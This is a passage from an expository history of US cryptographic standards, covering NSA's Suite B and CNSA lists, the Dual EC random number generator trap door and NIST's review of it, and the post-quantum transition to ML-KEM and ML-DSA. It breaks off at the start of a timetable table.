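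National security systems used public algorithms before AES. In 2004 CNSS's *Advisory Memorandum on the Retirement of Data Encryption Standard (DES) Based Cryptography* dealt with removing DES from these systems, some of which hold no classified information. NSA had also approved the signature standard for some classified data, but signatures don't conceal data. In 2003 a published policy for the first time allowed a public cipher, designed abroad, to encrypt TOP SECRET information.

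That policy also gave civilian users better evidence of AES's security than NSA's assurances had given them for DES. If NSA knew of a weakness in AES when it approved the cipher, it was risking American secrets, because foreign cryptographers might find the same weakness.

### The algorithms in Suite B

AES only encrypts data, so two offices that want to exchange secret files also need a way to agree on a key and check each other's identity. In February 2005 NSA announced Suite B, a list of public algorithms for all three tasks. Nextgov's *NSA posts notice about faster, lighter crypto* (2005) described it as part of a programme to modernise the government's cryptography that had run for several years "with little fanfare".

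Suite B used elliptic curves for public-key cryptography. A curve of this kind is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* mod *p*, where *p* is a large prime, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding *k* copies of a point *P* together gives another point, *kP*. A computer can do this quickly even when *k* is enormous, but nobody knows a fast way to get from *kP* back to *k*. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) is the elliptic-curve version of DSA, which depends on a similar problem.

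Elliptic Curve Diffie-Hellman (ECDH) lets two people agree on a key over an open line:

1. Alice picks a secret number *a* and sends Bob the point *aP*.
2. Bob picks a secret number *b* and sends Alice the point *bP*.
3. Alice multiplies Bob's point by *a*, and Bob multiplies Alice's by *b*. Both get *abP*, and they derive an AES key from it.

An eavesdropper sees *aP* and *bP* but can't work out *abP* from them. Ordinary Diffie-Hellman does the same with powers of a number instead of points on a curve.

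NSA preferred curves because they need much shorter keys than RSA. The best general attack on a curve with about *n* points takes roughly √*n* steps, so breaking P-256, which uses a 256-bit prime, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or what cryptographers call 128 bits of security. RSA is vulnerable to faster attacks, so it needs a 3,072-bit modulus to reach the same level and a 7,680-bit one to match the larger curve, P-384.

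NSA took every algorithm in Suite B from NIST's publications. The table compares the two lists, using the sizes NSA gave in 2009.

| Job | NIST's civilian standards | Suite B, up to SECRET | Suite B, up to TOP SECRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES with 128-, 192- or 256-bit keys; Triple DES, which applies DES three times | AES with 128-bit keys | AES with 256-bit keys |
| Signatures | DSA, RSA, or ECDSA on any of 15 recommended curves | ECDSA on P-256 | ECDSA on P-384 |
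| Key exchange | Ordinary or elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, among others | ECDH on P-256 | ECDH on P-384 |
| Hashing | SHA-1 and longer versions up to SHA-512 | SHA-256 | SHA-384 |

A product that met Suite B therefore used only algorithms that civilian agencies could also use, but many products that met NIST's standards did not meet Suite B. NSA considered 192-bit AES keys strong enough for TOP SECRET but left them out of Suite B so that more products would work together. Suite B also included a way to exchange keys, which NIST's 1994 signature standard had lacked.

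NSA also had a separate list, Suite A, for a small share of especially sensitive information. It contained classified algorithms that NSA said it would not release. By 2013 NSA described Suite A as a mixture of classified and unclassified algorithms for uses where Suite B might not be appropriate. So NSA still used secret ciphers, but it no longer treated them as necessary for all TOP SECRET information.

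Companies were wary of elliptic curves partly because the Canadian firm Certicom held patents on them. In 2003 NSA paid Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents, which it could sublicense to manufacturers of products for national security use. NSA's licence did not cover sales of the same products to banks.

### Why NSA wanted commercial products

NSA wanted soldiers to share urgent information with coalition partners that the United States did not usually work with, and federal agencies to share intelligence with local police and fire services. These partners needed compatible equipment, but the government could not easily give them devices that contained a classified cipher. A public list of algorithms let manufacturers build one product for all of them.

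But approving the algorithms did not make an ordinary commercial product safe for classified files. NSA evaluated such products through its own programmes, and manufacturers often needed a lot of help with their designs. NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme offered another route, putting one commercial product inside another.

Suppose an embassy sends classified files over the internet. One product encrypts each file, and a second product encrypts the result with a separate key. An attacker who gets through the outer product finds only more encrypted text. If each product had a one in a hundred chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both had one would be one in ten thousand. The benefit shrinks if the products share code. Layering also does little against a break in AES if both products use it.

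The programme works roughly like this:

1. NSA publishes a "capability package", a set of requirements for one kind of solution, including the algorithms it may use.
2. Manufacturers have their products certified against the security requirements for that type of product, and NSA lists the components that qualify.
3. An agency builds its solution from those components and registers it with NSA under the package.
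4. If part of the solution cannot meet the package, the agency asks NSA for a deviation.

A registered solution has to comply only with the package under which the agency registered it, so a new list of algorithms does not immediately make it unusable. In 2015 CNSS issued a policy on using commercial products in this way. NSA still controlled the requirements and the exceptions, but it depended on companies to build the parts and on NIST for the algorithms inside them.

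### August 2015

Agencies and companies were slow to move to elliptic curves. In 2010 NSA let them keep using RSA, DSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman with 2,048-bit moduli for information up to SECRET. CNSS called these "legacy" algorithms and required national security systems to stop using them by 1 October 2015.

Less than two months before that deadline, NSA announced that it planned to move to algorithms that could resist quantum computers. It advised anyone who had not yet switched to Suite B's curves not to spend much money on switching. NSA revised the wording after complaints and questions, but the 19 August version of its *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* was even blunter, calling elliptic-curve cryptography "not the long term solution many once hoped it would be".

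A quantum computer would use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer. A large enough one could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. It would weaken AES much less. The best known quantum attack on a *k*-bit key takes about 2^(*k*/2) steps, so a 256-bit key would still give 128 bits of security.

No such quantum computer existed, and NSA said it did not know whether one ever would. It argued for acting early because national security systems are slow to change. According to NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ*, published in January 2016, a new algorithm often takes 20 years to reach every national security system, and information may need protection for 30 years or more. On those figures, an algorithm that NSA chose in 2015 might still be going into service in 2035, to protect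 messages that had to stay secret until 2065. An enemy could record those messages and decrypt them later if a capable quantum computer were built.

Until new public-key algorithms were ready, NSA advised users with long-lived secrets to add a layer of encryption with large AES keys that the two ends had exchanged beforehand. Everyone else was to use a list that NSA called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite, later known as CNSA 1.0:

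| Algorithm | Size | Bits of security against ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 256-bit key | 256 |
| SHA | SHA-384 | 192 |
| ECDH and ECDSA | Curve P-384 | 192 |
| Diffie-Hellman | At least 3,072-bit modulus | 128 |
| RSA | At least 3,072-bit modulus | 128 |

The new list was stricter than Suite B in that it abolished the lower tier for SECRET. But it also allowed RSA and Diffie-Hellman, which had been due to disappear, to protect TOP SECRET information with less security than P-384 gave. If an agency used 3,072-bit RSA to send a 256-bit AES key, an attacker would target the RSA rather than the AES. NSA said it chose 3,072 bits after considering how long old equipment would stay in use and what that equipment could handle.

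RSA brought back another weakness, because people usually keep an RSA key for years and a thief who steals it can decrypt every recorded conversation that used it. With ECDH, the two ends normally generate new secret numbers for each conversation and then discard them. Suite B required this kind of key exchange, but NSA dropped the requirement for the convenience of people running older systems.

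NSA dropped its own signature algorithm, DSA, from the list without explanation. Pomcor, a small cryptography company, guessed in *NSA's FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B* that nobody was using it. The curve P-521 remained off the list, although it is stronger than P-384, because NSA wanted everyone's equipment to work together.

These changes were easiest for those who had not adopted Suite B. An agency with old RSA equipment could lengthen its keys, while one that had bought elliptic-curve products supporting only the sizes approved for SECRET information now had to upgrade. NSA thanked the companies that had implemented Suite B and told them that P-384 would still have a market.

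CNSS's *Use of Public Standards for Secure Information Sharing* (2016) made the list formal policy that October. It temporarily allowed systems that protected only unclassified data to keep 2,048-bit RSA and Diffie-Hellman. It also let NSA change the list by notifying CNSS, without a new policy, which gave NSA much more freedom over its list than NIST had over a FIPS. In July 2018 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet technical standards, reclassified its Suite B documents as historic.

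### What Koblitz and Menezes made of it

In *A riddle wrapped in a curve* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked why NSA had decided to "throw its Suite B program down the toilet". He was commenting on *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015), which weighed the theories then circulating. Neal Koblitz had a stake in the answer as one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, but he and Alfred Menezes were skeptical of most of them. They dismissed the idea that NSA had merely been careless, because it had revised the statement without changing its meaning.

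Many people suspected that NSA could break elliptic curves. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked documents that pointed to a trap door in Dual EC, a random number generator based on elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes replied that reports on the Snowden documents contained no sign that NSA was ahead of outsiders at attacking curves in general. NSA had also promoted elliptic curves for two decades. At a 1995 meeting on banking standards, when RSA's supporters were casting doubt on curves, NSA's representative left to make a phone call and returned with authority to endorse them for every federal agency. Recommending a system to the whole government would have been reckless if NSA knew of a mathematical weakness that Russia or China might also find.

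A narrower suspicion was that NSA had picked weak curves. Its mathematicians had generated the NIST curves around 1997 by putting a seed for each curve through the hash function SHA-1 and using the result to set the curve's coefficients. Nobody can work backwards from a chosen curve to a seed, so NSA would have had to try one seed after another until one produced a weak curve.

Koblitz and Menezes supposed that one in 2⁴⁰ of the 256-bit curves that pass the usual safety tests had a weakness known only to NSA. About one random curve in 2⁸ passes those tests, so NSA would have had to try about 2⁴⁸ seeds to find a weak one. There would then be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves in all, and it is hard to believe that outsiders would have missed such a large family for 18 years.

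Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later pointed out a cleverer search that would work with a family of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes conceded that they had overstated the difficulty, but calculated that this search would still take at least 2⁸⁶ operations, almost certainly too many for NSA in 1997.

The removal of P-256 seemed to suggest a new attack. If NSA could break a curve in the cube root of *n* steps instead of the square root, P-256 would provide only about 85 bits of security and P-384 would provide 128. Bernstein and Lange had published a method with that running time in 2013, but it first required a calculation too long to carry out. Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that NSA had found a better method.

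NSA explained three months later that some manufacturers were building only the sizes approved for SECRET, and their customers wanted to use the products for TOP SECRET. This fits the evidence better than an attack on elliptic curves does, because NSA dropped AES-128 and SHA-256 at the same time, and such an attack would not have been a reason to drop either.

The theory that NSA could break RSA, and wanted people to stay with it, has a similar problem, because NSA had just allowed its own customers to protect TOP SECRET information with RSA. Koblitz and Menezes found this theory more plausible than the theory that NSA could break elliptic curves, but called it speculation. They also doubted that NSA was rushing everyone towards post-quantum algorithms that it could already break, since foreign cryptographers would probably learn to break them too.

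NSA also did not seem to know of a quantum computer. The leaked documents showed that its research on one was part of a $79.7 million programme, a very small share of its budget. Koblitz and Menezes also described a theory that NSA hoped to trick Russia and China into wasting money on such machines, but they offered no evidence for it. Another theory was that RSA would outlast elliptic-curve cryptography because a quantum computer would need to be larger to break 3,072-bit RSA than to break elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes expected the time between the two breaks to be too short to plan around.

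The remaining explanations were money and politics. An NSA official told one company that the statement was mainly for government agencies with small security budgets, which might spend everything on elliptic-curve cryptography and have nothing left for the next change. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that this might make sense for agencies but objected that it made no sense for companies, which would now have an excuse to put off improvements they needed anyway.

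They took the political explanation more seriously. On this account, people would distrust anything NSA said about curves after the Dual EC scandal, and moving quickly to another subject offered a "clean slate". They reported that NSA had not consulted NIST, whose algorithms filled its list, or warned its usual contractors, and that it had surprised even researchers in its own defensive branch. They did not name their sources for these claims.

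The evidence now favours cost as the main reason for the change. Koblitz and Menezes did not discuss the October deadline in CNSS's published policy, which would soon have required operators of national security systems to pay for elliptic-curve cryptography. In its FAQ, NSA said it did not want to make them pay for two upgrades, and that some old systems would stay in use much longer than it had expected. These facts explain the timing, the return of RSA and the advice not to spend. Pomcor added that cynics might see the change as a way to avoid the embarrassment of missing the deadline.

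Budgets don't explain why NSA would withhold information from NIST, so it may also have wanted to distance itself from a scandal. But its concern about quantum computers was more than a pretext. In the FAQ, NSA said it expected NIST to standardise the replacements. Its later list, CNSA 2.0, consists of quantum-resistant algorithms that replace both RSA and the elliptic curves (NSA, 2024).

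## The Dual EC generator and NSA's part in civilian standards, 2004 to 2016

In June 2006, the year after NSA announced Suite B, NIST recommended the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual EC), a random number generator that NSA had built on the same kind of elliptic curves that Suite B used. NSA had supplied two constants in the generator, and anyone who knew a certain number linking them could predict its output.

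### How the generator works

Cryptography needs numbers that nobody can guess. AES keys, the secret numbers in Diffie-Hellman and the *k* in a DSA signature all come from a random number generator. A computer usually gathers a short random seed and runs an algorithm that stretches it into a long stream of bits. The algorithm keeps a secret number, called its state, which it updates at every step. An eavesdropper who learns the state can run the same algorithm and get the same keys, however strong the cipher is.

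Dual EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Its security, like that of Suite B's curves, depends on nobody having a fast way to get from *kP* back to *k*. Write *x*(*A*) for the *x*-coordinate of a point *A*, and *s* for the current state. Each step computes three numbers:

*r* = *x*(*sP*)

*t* = *x*(*rQ*)

*s*′ = *x*(*rP*)

The generator drops the first 16 bits of *t*, outputs the rest, and uses *s*′ as its next state. On the curve P-256, each step produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

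The output almost reveals the point *rQ*, so the design is safe only if nobody can get from *rQ* to *rP*, which gives the next state. But on these curves there is always some number *e* for which *eQ* = *P*, and anyone who knows it can multiply:

*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*

Two Microsoft researchers described the attack in 2007 (Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, gave the equations on a few slides). It works like this:

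1. The attacker takes one 30-byte block of output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
2. For each one, the attacker uses the curve's equation to look for a point with that *x*-coordinate. About half the values have no such point, which leaves about 32,000 candidates for *rQ*.
3. The attacker multiplies each candidate by *e*. The *x*-coordinate of the result is a candidate for the next state.
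4. The attacker runs the generator from each candidate state and keeps the ones that match the next bytes of real output.

Checking the candidates against two more bytes of output usually leaves only one or two. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page on a website about the affair, gives the output needed as 32 bytes. An eavesdropper can often collect that much without breaking into anything, because many protocols send some random numbers openly and use later ones as secret keys.

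Finding *e* from the two points alone takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256. But whoever makes the points can pick a number *d* first, publish *Q* = *dP*, and compute *e* as the inverse of *d* modulo the number of points on the curve. The published *Q* looks the same as one chosen at random, so nobody can tell from it whether its maker kept a trap door.

### From an industry committee to NIST

The fullest account of how Dual EC became a standard comes from the outside review that followed the scandal. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) includes minutes of NIST's briefings and separate reports by the experts the committee consulted.

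Work on a standard for random number generators began in 1998 in X9, an ANSI-accredited committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. NIST supplied the editor. NSA was a member and contributed two designs, including Dual EC, which the committee added to its draft in 2003. NIST contributed two others and concentrated on the designs closest to its expertise. In August 2003 the draft went to ISO, the international standards body, which published its own standard in 2005. That year NIST began adapting the X9 draft into Special Publication 800-90, which it published before X9 approved the original.

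NSA wanted an algorithm included, and it needed only NIST's staff to accept its advice, because NIST can issue a Special Publication without the Secretary of Commerce's approval. NSA did not need the standstill in the 1989 memorandum, which could only keep an algorithm out.

NIST and other members of X9 had several reasons to doubt the Dual EC points. In October 2004 NIST staff asked Cygnacom, a security company involved in the work, where the points came from. According to Bart Preneel, one of the reviewers, the answer was that NSA had said not to talk about it. In January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom filed a patent application that called the secret number relating the points an "escrow key" and showed how to choose points without creating one. Members of X9, including NIST, knew about the possible trap door that year. The application became public in July 2006, according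 to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

In 2006, researchers found a separate flaw in Dual EC. Some outputs were slightly more likely than others because the generator dropped too few bits. Dropping more would have fixed this and also made the trap door impractical. With half of the 256 bits missing, for example, an attacker would have had to try 2¹²⁸ possibilities. NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

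In March 2007, NIST added a step to the algorithm that made its trap door easier to exploit. In the 2006 version, the trap door was hard to use if the computer mixed additional input into the generator each time it asked for random bits. The new step removed this obstacle, as Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* explains. Outsiders did not notice until January 2014 that the step was a later addition.

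In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson presented the trap door at Crypto, a large research conference. They pointed out that the guideline did not explain how *Q* had been derived. They proved that whoever derived *Q* could have kept the secret number *e*, but not that anyone had. When Bruce Schneier wrote about the trap door in *Wired* that November, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew *e* and therefore had "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

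X9 and NIST tried to address the problem by adding an appendix that let users generate their own points. But the guideline recommended NSA's points, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation programme. NIST knew of nobody who had asked to validate a different pair. More than 50 validated products contained Dual EC, although NIST cautioned that this did not mean many people used it. Letting users generate their own points also carried a risk, since a manufacturer could choose points that gave it a trap door.

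### The reports of 2013

On 5 September 2013, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden to report on NSA's efforts to defeat encryption. EFF quotes a passage saying that classified NSA memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. According to Wikipedia's article *Dual EC DRBG*, *The New York Times* wrote that NSA had become the standard's "sole editor".

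By 10 September NIST was strongly advising against using Dual EC, and it reopened the guideline for comment. Nine days later the security company RSA advised developers against using Dual EC in BSAFE, its library of encryption code that other companies build into their software (Matthew Green, *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Cryptography Engineering, 2013). Dual EC was BSAFE's default generator. In December Reuters alleged that RSA had made Dual EC the default under a secret $10 million contract, according to Threatpost. NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guideline in April 2014.

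### What the evidence establishes about intent

NSA designed Dual EC and supplied both points, telling NIST only that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. It also argued against the change that would have closed the trap door. A leaked NSA document describes a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for public-key technology.

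Nobody outside NSA has published *e* or shown that NSA kept it. The claim that NSA deliberately weakened the standard rests on press accounts of the memos and on how well NSA's conduct fits the leaked programme. Among the reviewers, Ronald Rivest thought the standard "almost certainly" contained a trap door for NSA, and Edward Felten called one "highly likely", but Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or NSA had deliberately tried to weaken it. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, treat NSA's subversion of the standard as a fact, but a podcast episode from Security Cryptography Whatever, *Dual_EC_DRBG with Justin Schuh and Matthew Green* (2024), was still devoted to whether it was deliberate or a blunder.

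A deliberate trap door is a more likely explanation for NSA's points than the innocent one, and it better explains the secrecy, but it remains an inference. The innocent explanation is that the Defense Department already used Dual EC and NSA wanted existing equipment to qualify for NIST's validation. That would explain why NSA wanted its own points in the guideline, but not why everyone else should use them. Two computers don't need to produce the same random numbers, so NIST could have allowed other points without affecting existing devices, as Preneel pointed out. Lipner added that there were secure ways to generate the points in public.

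The evidence about NIST is weaker. Felten believed its staff had honestly thought there was no trap door. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit.

It is also unclear how much NSA could have read. Kostyuk and Landau write that the weakness made decryption easy, but Project Bullrun calls the basic attack "highly oversimplified" for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Whether the attack works depends on how much of the generator's output a program exposes, what else the program mixes in, and how often it adds fresh randomness. Rivest thought the damage to users might be small, because few may have used Dual EC, but that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable.

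Some people defend a trap door that only NSA can open because it would give NSA access without helping anyone else. Rivest noted that Dual EC might fit this description if NSA kept *e* secret and nobody else could compute it. Felten argued that none of the suspected trap doors in NIST's standards met that test, because each would also make users less safe from criminals and foreign intelligence services. With Dual EC, a spy who stole *e* could predict the same keys as NSA, and so could anyone who calculated *e* with a large quantum computer.

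### Why NIST deferred

Felten, one of seven experts whom NIST's review committee asked for individual views, said that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" when either the bias or the possible trap door should have been enough to remove the algorithm. A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked itself whether it thought there was a trap door, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question from the published equations, without judging NSA's honesty.

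NIST had no elliptic-curve experts on staff at the time, and its employees divided their attention among many projects. They had also worked with the same people for years. NIST blamed misplaced trust in NSA, an insular committee that resisted outside criticism, and poor records of the warnings. Felten thought working through X9 had made matters worse, because members of such a committee often accept a harmless-looking proposal from one determined colleague, and NIST then took too much of the committee's draft for granted.

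The experts worked from late April to early July and could not see NIST's correspondence with NSA because NSA was still reviewing it for release. Nobody from NSA attended their main meeting. The committee judged NIST's account thorough and honest given the records available, but it learned NSA's side almost entirely from NIST.

The committee wanted NIST to be able to reject NSA's advice. NIST had held that legal power since 1987 but had too few cryptographers. Rivest counted "just a handful" there and suggested an initial team of about 40. He also wanted NIST to ask NSA whether any other standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what NSA knew, and to replace suspect standards early if NSA refused to answer. The committee's chairman, whom FCW quotes as saying "this is mission impossible", doubted that NIST had the resources to do everything the reviewers wanted.

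Felten also compared the two memoranda between the agencies. The clause he quotes from the 2010 version still has the joint working group review techniques before the public sees them, but it no longer mentions the 60 days, the appeal to the President or the standstill. He found this closer to the law, which requires NIST only to consult. The change came four years after NIST published Dual EC, and NIST could have deferred to NSA even without the apparent veto.

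### The terms of 2016

NIST (2016) set out how it would work with NSA in NISTIR 7977, a report on how it develops cryptographic standards. It acknowledged that its own mission to promote strong cryptography could conflict with other agencies' law enforcement and national security missions. The terms that matter most for NSA are these:

- **Decisions.** NIST makes the final decision on what goes into a standard and must have enough expertise of its own to do so.
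- **Meetings.** A memorandum still governs the cooperation, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month.
- **Credit.** NIST publicly acknowledges every contribution that significantly affects a standard. If NSA employees designed an algorithm, NIST names NSA as the designer, though the law forbids it to reveal the names of some NSA staff.
- **Comments.** NIST posts and answers comments that NSA makes during the public comment period, just as it does for anyone else. It also promises to consider and acknowledge what NSA tells it at other times, including at the monthly meetings.

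These rules would have put NSA's name on Dual EC. Before 2014, NIST had often left NSA's contributors uncredited, partly because NSA took so long to clear their names for publication. NIST also promised to analyse any constants in a proposed algorithm, which would have raised the question of where *Q* came from.

Preneel had wanted NIST to publish the advice as well as acknowledge it, but NIST promised only to make every effort to give a "meaningful summary" when restricted information materially affects a standard. Outsiders have to trust NIST to recognise when that has happened. Both agencies normally review any documents about their joint work before NIST releases them under the Freedom of Information Act. NISTIR 7977 is NIST's own policy rather than a law, so NIST can change it.

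### Congress and the duty to consult

In May 2014 Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, proposed amending the law to remove NSA from the list of agencies that NIST must consult. House Science Committee Democrats' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Grayson of Florida* (2014) deleted only the words "the National Security Agency". The House science committee adopted it by voice vote on 21 May as part of a bill on research funding, according to Access Now. Grayson told colleagues that NIST would still consult NSA when it needed to.

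He proposed the same deletion that July in a separate bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 5099* (2014). LegiScan's *US HB5099* (2014) lists no action after the bill's referral to a subcommittee the next day.

Other proposals kept the duty to consult but limited what NSA could do with it. In June 2014 the House approved an amendment to the defence spending bill that barred NSA from using the money to consult NIST in a way that undermined security standards (*Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2015*, Congressional Record, 2014; *House adopts Amendment to Bar NSA From Meddling With Encryption Standards*). A year later the House voted to stop NIST from consulting NSA or the CIA to alter standards "except to improve information security", according to Mondaq. Grayson offered another amendment that month to stop intelligence agencies from interfering with standards (Chemical Facility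 Security News (2015) quotes his speech). Despite these efforts, the duty to consult is still in the law.

There is a good case for keeping NIST's duty to consult NSA. NSA's advice had strengthened the S-boxes in DES and the first version of NIST's hash function. The duty also helps NIST avoid standards that conflict with those for national security systems, many of which use NIST's algorithms. Lipner thought it would be "shortsighted" for NIST not to use NSA's expertise. Preneel also valued that expertise but would ideally have ended the duty, because NSA's willingness to weaken standards had damaged NIST's credibility.

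Repeal would probably have changed little, because NIST would still have had to consult the Defense Department, which includes NSA. NSA had also brought Dual EC to an industry committee, where it could have proposed the same algorithm even if NIST had no duty to consult it. The narrower ban could have applied only if someone had recognised the trap door. NSA had presented Dual EC as a secure generator, and in 2006 NIST trusted that claim.

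Critics could recognise the danger in Dual EC because NIST had published the algorithm in full. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the equations in the guideline, whereas Clipper's critics had been unable to examine its cipher. X9's work was harder to follow because outsiders had to subscribe or pay to read ANSI standards, and its members had discussed the possible trap door two years before most cryptographers heard of it. NIST's reasons for accepting the algorithm were even harder to check because it had handled the warnings informally and kept no clear record of its answers. The published equations were still enough to persuade many cryptographers to avoid Dual EC years before NIST advised against it.

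## CNSA 2.0 and the post-quantum transition, 2015 to 2026

NSA announced in 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms and left the choice of algorithms to NIST, which was still repairing its reputation after Dual EC.

The quantum threat to widely used encryption comes from a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, as the R Street Institute notes. RSA with a modulus of 33 shows how it works. Dividing successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23 and so on, reaching 1 at the tenth step. The remainder halfway through this cycle is 23, and the numbers on either side of it, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33. Those factors are the two secret primes. For a real modulus, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it quickly. A variant of the method breaks Diffie-Hellman and elliptic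 curves. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantum computer capable of these attacks at real key sizes, but Russell Vought, the director of OMB, expects that one may arrive in the coming decade.

### NIST's contest and NSA's part in it

NIST called for candidates in December 2016 and accepted 69 of them a year later. As it had done with AES, it published the designs and invited cryptographers everywhere to break them. It picked four algorithms in 2022 and issued the first three standards in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*:

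- ML-KEM (FIPS 203), which competed under the name Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key.
- ML-DSA (FIPS 204), formerly Dilithium, is the main algorithm for digital signatures.
- SLH-DSA (FIPS 205), formerly Sphincs+, also makes signatures. NIST issued it as a second line of defence because it relies on different mathematics.

NIST promised another signature standard based on the fourth algorithm, FALCON, and kept evaluating possible backups. The contest also exposed bad designs. In July 2022, two academics broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Cryptographers had been studying SIKE in public for almost five years, and NIST had just advanced it to another round.

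NSA did not submit a candidate algorithm to NIST's post-quantum standardization process. Rob Joyce, who ran NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in 2022 that the agency's mathematicians had tried to break the algorithms, had found them strong, and knew of no back doors. NIST acknowledged that it had heard from NSA but said it had made the decisions itself.

Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who had worked out how NSA could search for weak curves more cleverly, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records of what NSA had told NIST. In August 2022 he sued NIST, alleging that it was withholding them. In 2023 he also accused NIST of overstating the strength of the smallest version of Kyber. He said that NIST, in estimating the work an attack would take, had multiplied two figures it should have added. Dustin Moody, who led NIST's project, replied that the question had no scientifically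 certain answer and that NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis.

Bernstein had a stake in the outcome, since he had helped design several candidates, including Sphincs+ and a lattice scheme that lost to Kyber. His complaint about secrecy is still fair. After Dual EC, NIST promised to acknowledge what NSA told it, but he had to sue for the records, as CPSR had done over the signature standard. Neither his lawsuit nor his arithmetic shows that NSA can break Kyber. The dispute over the arithmetic matters little to NSA's own customers, because NSA does not let them use Kyber's smallest version.

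### How ML-KEM hides a key

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker can also treat breaking them as solving a set of simultaneous equations, each with a small error. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but each step of the algebra adds the errors together until they hide the solution.

An example with a single secret number shows how the errors can protect a message without destroying it. Every result is the remainder after division by 97. Alice's secret is 5. She multiplies it by 23, adds an error of 1, and publishes 23 and the result, 19.

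1. Bob picks a small number, 2, and multiplies both of Alice's published numbers by it, which gives 46 and 38. He adds small errors of his own, making them 47 and 37.
2. To send a 1, he adds 48, about half of 97, to the second number and gets 85. To send a 0, he would leave it alone.
3. Alice multiplies 47 by her secret 5 and subtracts the result from 85. The remainder is 44.
4. Since 44 is close to 48, she knows that Bob sent a 1. If he had sent a 0, she would have got 93, which is only 4 short of 97 and therefore counts as close to 0.

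ML-KEM divides by 3,329 and uses secret numbers in blocks of 256, with two blocks in ML-KEM-512, three in ML-KEM-768 and four in ML-KEM-1024. Within each block, the multipliers repeat one row of 256 numbers in shifted order, with some changes of sign. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice. The repetition makes the arithmetic fast and the keys short, but it creates a pattern that an attacker might exploit. FrodoKEM, a candidate that NIST passed over, uses unrelated multipliers, and its public key is about 13 times as long as that of ML-KEM-768.

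### Two lists

NSA published CNSA 2.0 in September 2022, two months after NIST announced its choices. It took the algorithms from NIST again, but allowed fewer of them:

| Job | NIST's civilian standards | CNSA 2.0 | What NSA leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-512, -768 or -1024 | ML-KEM-1024 | The two smaller sizes |
| Signatures in general | ML-DSA-44, -65 or -87; SLH-DSA | ML-DSA-87 | The two smaller sizes and all of SLH-DSA |
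| Signing software and firmware | The same, or LMS and XMSS | LMS or XMSS; also ML-DSA-87 | SLH-DSA |
| Encryption | AES with 128-, 192- or 256-bit keys | AES with 256-bit keys | The two shorter keys |
| Hashing | The SHA-2 and SHA-3 families | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | SHA-256, and SHA-3 except inside hardware |

NSA requires the largest lattice sizes at every classification level. The reasoning is the same as for CNSA 1.0, the 2015 list, which dropped the lower tier for SECRET because some manufacturers were building only that tier.

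The omission of SLH-DSA leaves NSA's new public-key algorithms dependent on structured lattices for everything except software and firmware. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), OMB's instructions to civilian agencies, describes SLH-DSA as a robust fallback that does not depend on lattices. It also lists the algorithm's drawbacks, slow signing and signatures that can run to tens of kilobytes, which are probably why NSA leaves it out. Like SLH-DSA, the software and firmware algorithms LMS and XMSS rely on hash functions. Their signatures are much shorter, but they draw on a limited stock of one-time keys. The signer must record which keys it has used, because two signatures made with the same key can let someone forge a third. A manufacturer that signs firmware a few times a year can manage this, but a busy web server would struggle.

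NSA gives firmware priority because some devices cannot change how they verify updates. A device checks a signature to confirm that an update comes from its manufacturer. If the algorithm for that check is built into permanent hardware, an update cannot replace it, and the owner eventually has to buy a new device.

### Two timetables

President Trump set dates for the most important civilian systems in Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which he signed on 22 June. Some accounts misnumber it 14409, which is a separate order on AI. Two days later Vought told agencies how to carry it out and added a final target for everything else. Neither set of civilian deadlines applies to national security systems, which follow the dates in NSA's 2024 FAQ on CNSA 2.0:

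| Date | National security systems | Other federal systems |
|---|---|---|
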